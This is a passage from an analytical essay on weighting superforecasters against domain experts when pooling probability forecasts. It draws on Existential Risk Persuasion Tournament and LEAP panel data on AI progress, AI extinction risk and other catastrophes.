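If the 30% claim were true of superforecasters and domain experts, a weight of 0.7 on superforecasters would be much too low, and the experts should get no weight. With a 10% advantage, 0.7 is almost ideal. With a 3% advantage, equal weights do slightly better than 0.7, and at 4% the two perform equally well. These figures depend on how much the groups disagree. If their probabilities differed by only 10 percentage points, even a 3% advantage would justify a weight of 0.8.

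Leech and Yagudin suspect that the best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts without training in probabilities. In one of their examples, Metaculus users beat a panel of experts at predicting US deaths and cases from COVID-19. But in another, US intelligence, clearly helped a lot by secret information, was warning of a Russian invasion of Ukraine well before mid-February 2022, when Metaculus users first gave it a probability above 50%.

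Warren Hatch of Good Judgment replied to Arb that most of the studies in the review had not included superforecasters. He also objected to setting the two groups against each other, and wrote that the best results come from combining superforecasters and experts as much as possible. That supports pooling in general but doesn't indicate how to divide the weight. The disease study suggests also looking for individuals who have both kinds of skill. Such a person doesn't fit neatly into either group in the rule, and finding more of them could improve the forecasts more than adjusting w.

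### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT gives a more direct comparison, because superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions between June and October 2022. The questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 172 questions, while *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) counts 59, presumably because many of the 59 asked about several dates.

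Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, according to a 2025 post by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a series of forum posts, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The difference is small in practice, since with one vote per person the superforecasters' weight would be 53% on the first count and 47% on the second.

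The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then joined groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the merged groups debated the questions and forecast again. The fourth stage was a last round of updating, which ended on 31 October. Participants could win prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for explanations that helped others forecast better.

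Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument between superforecasters and experts didn't change either side's views much. The experts remained more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, so the choice of weight still affects the combined probability.

### Thirty-eight resolved questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The questions covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

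Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering within their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between an average participant and one who beats 57% of the others. The differences between groups were not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

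If superforecasters and experts are equally accurate, the best weight on superforecasters is 0.5. The results on resolved questions are the most relevant evidence on the fixed-weight rule, and they do not support a weight of 0.7.

The XPT result doesn't rule out a weight of 0.7 either. If the two groups' forecasts typically differed by 20 percentage points, 0.7 would be the best weight when the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.016 lower than the experts'. With the amount of chance variation assumed earlier, the difference between the groups' average scores over 38 yes-or-no questions has a standard error of about 0.027, so a lead of 0.016 couldn't be distinguished from chance. Detecting it reliably would take more than 400 questions. Many XPT questions asked for quantities, which carry more information than a yes or no, but the sample is still small.

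The comparison also appears to be between individual members of each group, whereas the rule combines two medians. Two groups whose members are equally accurate can have medians of very different quality. Suppose the errors of every member of both groups have a variance of 1, and the correlation between any two members' errors is 0.6 for superforecasters and 0.3 for experts. The average of 80 superforecasters then has an error variance of about 0.6, and the average of 80 experts has one of about 0.3. The group with more varied opinions would deserve more weight, even though its members are no better individually. Superforecasters use similar methods and often the same public sources, so their errors could easily be more correlated, but experts from a single field may think alike too.

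The median of all participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups. Most of this gain probably comes from averaging many people of any kind, so it doesn't measure the benefit of mixing superforecasters with experts. But it suggests that having enough forecasters matters more than the choice between the two groups.

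The institute also tested two simple rules, one that always predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of all participants did slightly better than the no-change rule, though the evidence is weak, and it showed no advantage over the trend rule. The institute attributes this to many questions being about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that move slowly. On questions like these, adding a trend line to the pool as a third source might well help more than changing w.

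### The questions about AI

The two groups' forecasts differed widely on AI. Three questions were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (an exam covering dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts). Another was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened. The last two columns show the result of applying the updating formula to each question separately, starting from a weight of 0.5 or 0.7 on superforecasters.

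| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Weight after starting at 0.5 | Weight after starting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.21 | 0.38 |

For the Olympiad, Bayes' rule lowers a starting weight of 0.5 on the superforecasters to 0.023/(0.023 + 0.086), or about 0.21. The experts also thought the result unlikely, but they gave it nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, and for a given starting weight, the new weight depends only on that ratio.

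The results of the four questions weren't independent, because all of them depended on how fast AI improved in general. Someone who learned in 2022 that AI would soon win gold at the Olympiad would have raised the other three probabilities a great deal. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000, which presumably hardly any superforecaster believed. Going through the questions in turn, using each new weight as the start for the next, would multiply the ratios to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour and reduce a weight of 0.5 to 0.015, but that calculation is valid only for independent results.

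The right calculation requires the probability each group gave to all four results together. Suppose, at the other extreme, that both groups were sure an AI good enough for Olympiad gold would also reach the three benchmark scores. The probability of all four results is then just the probability of the gold medal, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The benchmarks add no further evidence, so the weight on superforecasters falls only to 0.21. The correct weight lies between 0.015 and 0.21, probably much nearer to 0.21.

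Any of these weights would be misleading for other subjects, because the superforecasters did worst on the AI questions. The two groups did equally well over all 38 questions, so the superforecasters must have done better than the experts on some of the others, such as those about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Both groups were much too optimistic, but the superforecasters were closer each time. Someone who looked only at these two questions would raise w.

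The common pattern seems to be that the superforecasters expected less change than the experts did, in both AI and climate technology. They were more accurate than the experts when change was slow and less accurate when it was fast. If that is the main difference between the groups, w mostly controls how much change the pooled forecast predicts, and its best value depends on how quickly the subject is changing. A high w would suit slow-changing subjects, but one would have to identify them in advance.

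On AI, there is some reason to think that the experts knew more and didn't just happen to lean the right way. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* reviews predictions on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks from Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Results on both had surprised Hypermind's forecasters for the second year in a row. The review's author had warned beforehand that their median prediction of 72.5% for MMLU looked too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%. Making that argument required knowledge of the models rather than special skill with probabilities. Arb had also suggested that expertise might help more in complex fields such as machine learning, but gave the idea only a 40% probability.

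This supports a lower w on AI than on geopolitics, but the evidence amounts to one or two independent observations. Even a w of 0 would not have made the pool good, because the experts gave the four AI results an average probability of only 24.6%. The superforecasters' average was 9.7%. A pool with a w of 0.7 would have given 14.2%, and one with equal weights 17.2%.

### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute is collecting a longer record through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), participants receive new questions every month, and the experts include computer scientists and economists.

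The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts and 58 superforecasters took part in the second round. If everyone were weighted equally, the superforecasters would have 17% of the weight. A w of 0.7 would give each superforecaster about as much weight as eleven experts. The experts came from several professions, including 97 from policy research organisations and 63 from computer science, so their median reflects more than the views of people who build AI.

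Participants in that round estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Under the updating formula, whichever group had given AI the higher probability of success should gain weight. But the result reflects the same fast progress as the four XPT questions, so it isn't a fully independent fifth observation.

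One question in the fifth round, published in February 2026, reversed the usual pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, and the superforecasters expected this sooner than any other group, with a median of 2028. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment disputed the description of them as "bullish". The institute judged that AI had probably matched superforecasters by July 2026, so their forecast looks the closest so far, though even it may have been too late. The superforecasters were the domain experts on this question because forecasting is their profession.

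The eighth round, in June 2026, is likely to produce scores quickly because, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, it included near-term forecasts for a benchmark run by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. It also repeated a first-round question about AI's effect on society by 2040. Comparing the answers from the two rounds shows whether the two groups are moving closer together, but not which is right.

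LEAP could eventually show which forecasters deserve extra weight on AI. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute says that both groups had underestimated progress on benchmarks, and that it hopes to identify the most accurate forecasters. In 2026, Josh Rosenberg, its chief executive, called the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI capabilities underwhelming. Both groups often predicted too little progress, with some exceptions. Rosenberg thought it would be much more useful to find particular experts whom people should trust. If LEAP finds such people, weighting them individually would make more sense on AI questions than giving one share to all superforecasters and another to all experts.

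In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute also published *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, on whether AI language models could help people cause biological disasters. Rosenberg describes superforecasters and experts as relatively aligned on this subject, unlike on AI progress. When the groups agree, the choice of w makes little difference to the estimate. Both groups could still be wrong, though, and it will take a long time to score them on a rare disaster. If one group gave it a 0.5% chance each year and the other 1%, ten years without a disaster would raise the first group's weight from 0.5 to only about 0.51.

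The next large set of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If it happens, a weight of 0.7 on the superforecasters should fall to about 0.21. If it doesn't, the weight should rise only to 0.72, because both groups thought that outcome was much more likely.

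## What the weight does to estimates of existential risk

The XPT's main questions were about disasters by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as one that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, while the median expert gave 20% and 6%. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives separate medians for AI. The table adds the pooled estimate at three weights on the superforecasters.

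| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 | w = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% | 14.5% | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 7.07% | 5.09% | 3.12% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 1.69% | 1.17% | 0.64% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.31% | 0.22% | 0.12% |

Superforecasters and experts nearly agreed on the risk of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes. The superforecasters' median was 0.0043%, and the median of all participants was about 0.005%, so the experts' median can't have been very different.

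In percentage points, the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But the experts' probability of extinction is 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear war, so the choice of w matters about as much, proportionally, for nuclear war as for AI.

Karger explains in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that either comparison can be the right one. Someone who multiplies a probability by the damage a disaster would do should care about ratios, because a tenfold difference in the probability makes a tenfold difference in the expected damage. Someone who wants to keep a risk below a fixed level, which in his example is 5%, should care about percentage points. The experts' 12% for an AI catastrophe would have to fall by more than half to meet that target, while the superforecasters' 2% already meets it. The pool gives 5.09% at w = 0.7 and 4.99% at w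 = 0.71, so whether the pooled estimate meets the target depends on the second decimal place of the weight, and nobody can justify the weight to even one decimal place.

### AI extinction at different weights

For AI extinction by 2100, the two kinds of pool give:

| Weight on superforecasters | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00% | 3.00% |
| 0.5 | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 0.7 | 1.17% | 0.71% |
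| 0.75 | 1.04% | 0.64% |
| 0.9 | 0.64% | 0.47% |
| 1 | 0.38% | 0.38% |

When the weight on superforecasters, w, is 0.75, switching from the linear to the logarithmic pool lowers the estimate as much as keeping the linear pool and raising w to 0.9 would. In the linear pool, the experts' forecasts contribute 0.90 of the 1.17 percentage points at w = 0.7, and more than half of the total whenever w is below 0.89.

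For AI extinction, a weight of 0.7 also gives superforecasters less influence than weighting each group by its size would. The medians come from 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts, so weighting by size would give the superforecasters 75%. A w of 0.7 gives each AI expert 1.3 times the weight of each superforecaster. For extinction from any cause, where experts from every field count, weighting by size gives a w of only about 0.5, so 0.7 does put extra weight on superforecasters.

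The groups disagree much more about earlier dates:

| AI extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Linear, w = 0.7 | Logarithmic, w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 | 0.0061% | 0.0005% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 | 0.35% | 0.09% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 | 1.17% | 0.71% |

For 2030, the shortest-range of the three questions, the linear pool is 61 times the superforecasters' estimate, and almost 99% of it comes from the experts. Even at w = 0.9, it would be 21 times the superforecasters' estimate. Anyone who adopted the rule because they trusted superforecasters on short-range questions would therefore get a number that barely depends on the superforecasters' estimate.

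### Choices that matter as much as the weight

Moving w from 0 to 1 changes the estimate for AI extinction by 2100 by a factor of 7.9. Individual answers varied far more. Across all participants, excluding answers of exactly zero, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%. Among superforecasters alone, the highest answer was around 100 billion times the lowest.

The answers are so spread out that the choice of average can change the result more than any change in w. Converting each person's answer into a constant annual risk from 2023 to 2100 gives a mean of 0.120%, a median of 0.0129% and a geometric mean of 0.0055%. The mean is about 9 times the median and 22 times the geometric mean.

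The effect is even stronger for 2030. In the tournament's first stage, one superforecaster put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2030 at 21.9%. In a group of 88, that answer alone would make the mean at least 0.25%, about 2,500 times the superforecasters' final median.

Seven of the 163 people gave AI extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly 0, and six of those seven were superforecasters. These zeros hardly affect a median, but a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so the analyst has to drop or replace them. Dropping them gives a geometric mean of about 0.43% over the whole period. Replacing each with one in a million gives about 0.30%, and replacing each with one in a quadrillion gives about 0.12%. The analyst's treatment of these seven answers can therefore change the estimate by a factor of three or more.

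The next table starts from the linear pool of medians at w = 0.7 and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | AI extinction by 2100 | Relative to 1.17% |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5 | 1.69% | 1.4 times |
| w = 0.9 | 0.64% | 0.6 times |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.71% | 0.6 times |
| Answers from the first round | 2.15% | 1.8 times |
| Metaculus in place of the superforecasters | 2.23% | 1.9 times |
| Only the best predictors of other people's answers | 0.13% | 0.1 times |

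The first-round medians were 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. Hadshar lists the Metaculus figure, 1.9%, for comparison, but the Metaculus question may not have matched the XPT's exactly.

The last row covers the fifth of each group who best predicted what other superforecasters and experts would say, which is what the XPT rewarded on questions about dates after 2030. In these subgroups, the median probability of extinction from AI fell to 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for AI experts. Pooling those medians gives an estimate almost nine times lower, a bigger change than w could produce on its own. However, the subgroups had only 16 superforecasters and 5 AI experts, and nobody knows whether people who are better at predicting their colleagues' answers are also more accurate about the year 2100.

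The superforecasters' median probabilities for extinction from AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for extinction from any cause. The forecasters may have been allowing for unknown dangers, or the gap may arise because medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total. Either way, pooling the estimates for each cause and adding the results will give a lower total than pooling the estimates for extinction from any cause.

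### Who counts as a superforecaster

Some other forecasters with good records are much more worried about AI than the XPT's superforecasters. The usual example is Samotsvety, a small forecasting group. Thirteen of its members gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came before sufficiently advanced AI. This figure can't replace the superforecasters' 0.38% in the formula, or be pooled with it, because the two estimates concern different events. An AI could take control without reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, or even killing 10% of it. Still, the difference in definitions probably doesn't explain a gap that large.

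There are also doubts about some of the people in the XPT group. One participant wrote afterwards that the organisers had apparently counted them as a superforecaster, although they didn't think they were one. Another recalled answers that gave an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. These are anecdotes from a few of the teams, and medians limit the effect of careless answers.

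### Who counts as an expert

The label "expert" covers an even wider range of views. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who considers it effectively zero. Both are well-known AI researchers. With the superforecasters at 0.38% and w at 0.7, a panel that shared Yampolskiy's view would produce a pooled estimate of about 30%, and one that shared LeCun's would produce 0.27%.

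The same survey found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew the least about them were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them. If learning the arguments causes the worry, a panel should favour safety specialists, but if the worry comes first, favouring them would raise the panel's risk estimate by selecting people who were already worried.

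The XPT's organisers had two analysts independently classify applicants by their publications and work history, with a third person settling disagreements. The resulting group of experts was far from a random sample of their professions. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report quoted by a reader under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The effective altruism movement has long treated existential risk, and AI in particular, as a priority. Another reader notes that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspects that the experts who volunteered for such an unusual project were more open than most to unorthodox ideas.

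Karger also sees selection working in the other direction. The experts who worry most may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the risks weren't real, so those who did take part may be more worried than superforecasters in general. He is not very concerned about selection among the experts, because their estimates resemble those in earlier surveys. But those surveys are open to selection too. One large survey of AI researchers in 2022 had a response rate of about 17%, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer.

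If a more representative panel of experts had given 2% for AI extinction instead of 3%, the pooled estimate at w = 0.7 would have fallen from 1.17% to 0.87%. Raising w to 0.81 would have about the same effect. People who seem to disagree about how far to trust experts could therefore partly be disagreeing about which experts to ask.

### Anchoring and tiny probabilities

XPT participants received background material that included earlier forecasts of AI risk. Four of the seven figures listed were 5%, and the others were 10%, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%. The AI experts' first-round median of 6% is close to the most common figure. One participant, who put AI extinction at 22%, thought that others had treated the 10% in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* as the pessimistic extreme and hadn't wanted to go above it. If so, anchoring could have lowered some answers as well as raised others.

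The strongest evidence that wording matters comes from the public. Karger's team asked several hundred people, recruited online, about the same risks. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI, both between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. The team then showed the same people a list of eight or ten unlikely events with known probabilities and asked again. The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI, 750,000 and 600,000 times lower.

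The 1 in 15 million figure is not reliable evidence of the public's real opinion. When the researchers removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest figure still on it. They may have meant only that extinction is very unlikely. The second survey also seems to have asked for odds instead of percentages, and readers of the announcement disagreed about which change affected the answers more.

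People who use percentages often think of anything below about 10% as small. Karger mentions an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of it causing human extinction at about 15%. Reference points can distort estimates, but they can also improve them. When Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, her first guess was below one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her guess to 1 in 70,000, which was much closer to the right answer of around 1 in 50,000.

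An employee of the institute thought that framing would affect the tournament's participants less than the public, since most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but as a reader replied, the effect on the public was a factor of nearly a million, so a smaller effect could still be very large. If the new wording lowered the superforecasters' answers a thousandfold and the experts' ten thousandfold, their estimates for AI extinction would be 0.00038% and 0.0003%. The pooled estimate would be more than 3,000 times lower, and w would hardly matter because the two groups would nearly agree.

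The experts' susceptibility matters most because the linear pool at w = 0.7 can't fall below 0.90% unless their estimate falls. When the interview appeared in September 2024, the institute hadn't repeated the test with either group.

### Estimates since 2022

All these figures date from October 2022 or earlier, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that by 2070 AI would be able to replace human labour cheaply or change the world as much as that would. When asked to assume this, they raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. At w = 0.7, the pooled estimate rises from 0.76% to 2.5%. Someone who now assumes such AI will arrive by 2070 should therefore start from something like 2.5%, before considering whether to change w.

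Experts and superforecasters have both since come to expect more from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in spring 2026, members of LEAP, its continuing panel, expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. This doesn't show whether their estimates of catastrophe rose or fell, because people can expect both larger benefits and larger harms.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has newer estimates, from a survey in May and June 2026. It used the XPT's definition of catastrophe but asked about two scenarios. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' medians for an AI catastrophe were:

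| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even assuming rapid progress, the figure for 2100 is below the 12% that the XPT's AI experts gave without that assumption. Experts may have become less worried, but the XPT figure also came from 30 AI experts, while LEAP's panel is much larger and more mixed. If the change of panel explains the difference, it is another sign of how much e depends on the choice of experts.

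The institute's summary gives the superforecasters' median only for a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Their median was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public. Pooling the superforecasters and experts gives 66% at w = 0.5 and 67.6% at w = 0.7, so more weight on superforecasters raises the estimate slightly. Superforecasters evidently don't give low answers to every question about AI and harm, and their scepticism in the XPT seems to have been about extreme outcomes.

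### One number or two

The Forecasting Research Institute publishes the two groups' estimates separately. Karger describes them as a baseline for discussion, so that people in a policy debate can say whether they are more or less worried than each group, and why. He advises anyone making a decision to run the analysis with both numbers. If 0.38% and 3% lead to the same choice, the analyst doesn't need to decide whom to trust, but if they lead to different choices, the analyst should be less confident in the result.

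Rodriguez objects that people sometimes have to pick a number. A funder with one budget can't spend it according to both estimates. Most people won't work out their own probability, so they will defer to somebody, and an explicit weight at least shows how they did it. Someone who refuses to choose a weight but still decides whether to fund a project has acted as if the weight were in some range.

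There is a way to make a decision without settling on a precise weight. Suppose a precaution is worth its cost only if the risk is above some threshold T, which lies between the two groups' estimates. The pool equals T when

$$w_T = \frac{e - T}{e - s}$$

With T at 1% for AI extinction, the break-even weight under the linear pool is (3 − 1)/(3 − 0.38), or 0.76. Anyone whose weight on superforecasters is below that, such as 0.5 or 0.7, should take the precaution. Under the logarithmic pool, the break-even weight is only 0.53, so a person with a w of 0.7 would have to choose between the two pools before deciding on the precaution.

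In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) uses these estimates to assess whether speeding up science does more good than harm, given that faster progress in biology could bring forward deadly engineered pandemics. From the XPT answers, Clancy estimates that the experts' figure for the annual risk of extinction is 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of the model, the experts' forecasts imply that speeding up science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than 100 years of current social welfare, and that threshold is vastly higher with the superforecasters' forecasts. Clancy presents both sets of results and leans towards the superforecasters.

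A single pooled estimate can hide how much the two groups disagree. Suppose, as a simplification, that the break-even value of the future is inversely proportional to the extinction risk. It would then be 14,000 years of current welfare using the superforecasters' estimate, compared with 100 using the experts'. A linear pool gives about 330 years at w = 0.7 and 940 years at w = 0.9, both much closer to the experts' figure. A logarithmic pool at w = 0.7 gives about 3,200. A reader who saw only "330 years" would not know that the superforecasters' estimate implied a figure more than forty times as high.

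*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also keeps the estimates apart. It sets out several scenarios for AI and growth, each with its own probability of doom. The XPT's 0.38%, labelled "Superforecasters", belongs to a scenario called "Nothing Ever Changes". This keeps each probability with the view of the world that produced it. But without weights on the scenarios, readers can't calculate an expected value to guide their decisions when the scenarios favour different actions.

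Pooling also hides how much further research could help. A pooled 1.17% could mean that everyone says about 1.17%, or that one group says 0.38% and the other 3%. In the second case, finding out which group is closer to the truth could change a decision and might be worth paying a lot for. A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute deliberately brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned participants, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The linear pool at w = 0.7 is 6.1%, about 50 times the sceptics' figure and less than a third of the concerned group's.

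That project also showed that much of the disagreement was about timing. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance to a broader set of bad outcomes from AI, and the sceptics gave 30%. Pooling those answers gives a figure between 30% and 40% whatever the weight. Someone who saw only the 6.1% for 2100 would not learn that the sceptics also thought serious trouble from AI was fairly likely eventually.

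Disagreement about probabilities did not always lead to disagreement about priorities. Before and after the XPT, the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, even though the superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as an AI one. In the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear war first and AI second only when dividing $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on these risks.

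## Whether the weight can be tested on questions that do not resolve

Nobody can fit a weight for human extinction by 2100 to data, because the formula for the best weight needs scores and this question has none. Waiting for the answer would hardly help. Suppose w, the weight on superforecasters, starts at 0.7, and the probabilities of extinction from AI are the XPT's 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from experts. If humanity survives the century, Bayes' rule raises w only to 0.706. If AI causes extinction, w should fall to 0.23, but with fewer than 5,000 people left, the update would come too late to be useful.

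Prizes for accuracy don't work either. Anyone who collects a prize in 2100 lives in a world that survived, and in that world the lowest probability has the best Brier score. Someone who believes 3% and wants the money does best by reporting 0%. The Brier score normally rewards honesty because forecasters are penalized heavily for giving a low probability to something that happens, but in this case nobody would be alive to be penalized.

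Disasters that leave most people alive avoid this problem, but they are rare, so it takes a long time to tell good forecasters from bad ones. Suppose one forecaster gives such events a 0.1% chance each year and another gives them 1%. Each uneventful year multiplies the odds that the first is right by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. It would take 331 uneventful years to go from even odds to 20 to 1, and a single event would divide the odds by ten. Picking the right forecaster at least 95% of the time, whichever one that is, takes about 630 independent yearly questions, compared with about two dozen to tell a forecaster who says 10% from one who says 40%. Asking about ten risks at once would cut the wait to 63 years, but only if the risks were independent.

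Some rare events have known frequencies, so researchers can check estimates of their probability without waiting for outcomes. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger suggests asking people for the chance that lightning or a falling fridge will kill someone. A single question is then enough to show that an answer of 1% is worse than one of 0.1%. Pavel Atanasov, who works with Karger's institute, was running a large experiment of this kind in 2024 to find out which ways of asking produce the best answers. The same questions could show whether superforecasters handle small probabilities better than experts do, but not which group understands pandemics or AI better.

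### Whether accuracy lasts over longer periods

The usual argument for giving superforecasters extra weight on distant questions is that their short-run skill carries over to longer horizons, and there is little evidence either way. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for past forecasts of events at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them. Many were too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Forecasters rarely gave probabilities. The forecasts also usually had no simple baseline for comparison, so a high success rate might only mean that the questions were easy.

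Most Good Judgment Project forecasts looked one to six months ahead, but some looked further. A footnote in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, another copy of Muehlhauser's review, describes an unpublished project report on accuracy at different time horizons. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were on the right side of 50% roughly as often as chance would predict. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and about as well as they did 125 days before closing. Muehlhauser considers this compatible with a fairly slow decline over longer periods. That is encouraging, but the XPT's participants were forecasting about 76 times further ahead than 375 days when they gave answers for 2100. On Metaculus, an analysis by the blogger niplav found that predictions got less accurate as the time to resolution got longer.

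The longest scored record comes from Tetlock's earlier project on expert political judgment. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Some were about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and confirm it with a test explosion, and others were about which borders would change. They chose these subjects because they change slowly. A specialist might know which countries were likely to build a bomb, whereas nobody could be expected to name the US president 25 years ahead.

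Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on borders, where specialists had no advantage in shorter-term forecasts. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, concludes that these results undercut the common claim that specialists can hardly beat well-informed generalists.

This is some of the best evidence for giving experts more than 30% of the weight on long-range questions about technology, but it is weak. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge small samples, a flawed probability scale and a schedule that gave forecasters little time to think. They defined experts as people with postgraduate training in a relevant discipline who saw the topic as central to their professional identity. The generalists weren't superforecasters, since nobody had yet identified any.

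The result also depends on how history happened to turn out, because over 25 years one event that nearly occurred can decide which group looks more skilled. The experts' lead grew when the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and it disappeared when they rescored them as if a nuclear war had taken place.

Superforecasters may also be better at calculating how risk accumulates over time in long-range forecasts. If an event has an independent 1% chance each year, its chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Tetlock and colleagues describe two common shortcuts that get this badly wrong. Adding the yearly chances gives 100%, and averaging them gives 1%. A specialist who understands the yearly risk perfectly could still take one of these shortcuts and give a poor answer for 2100. Someone used to working with probabilities is less likely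 to make this mistake.

### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The XPT offers an indirect test. If the skill that makes people accurate in the short run also leads them to low estimates of risk, the participants who did best on the resolved questions should have given the lowest estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. It concludes that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-term estimates to believe.

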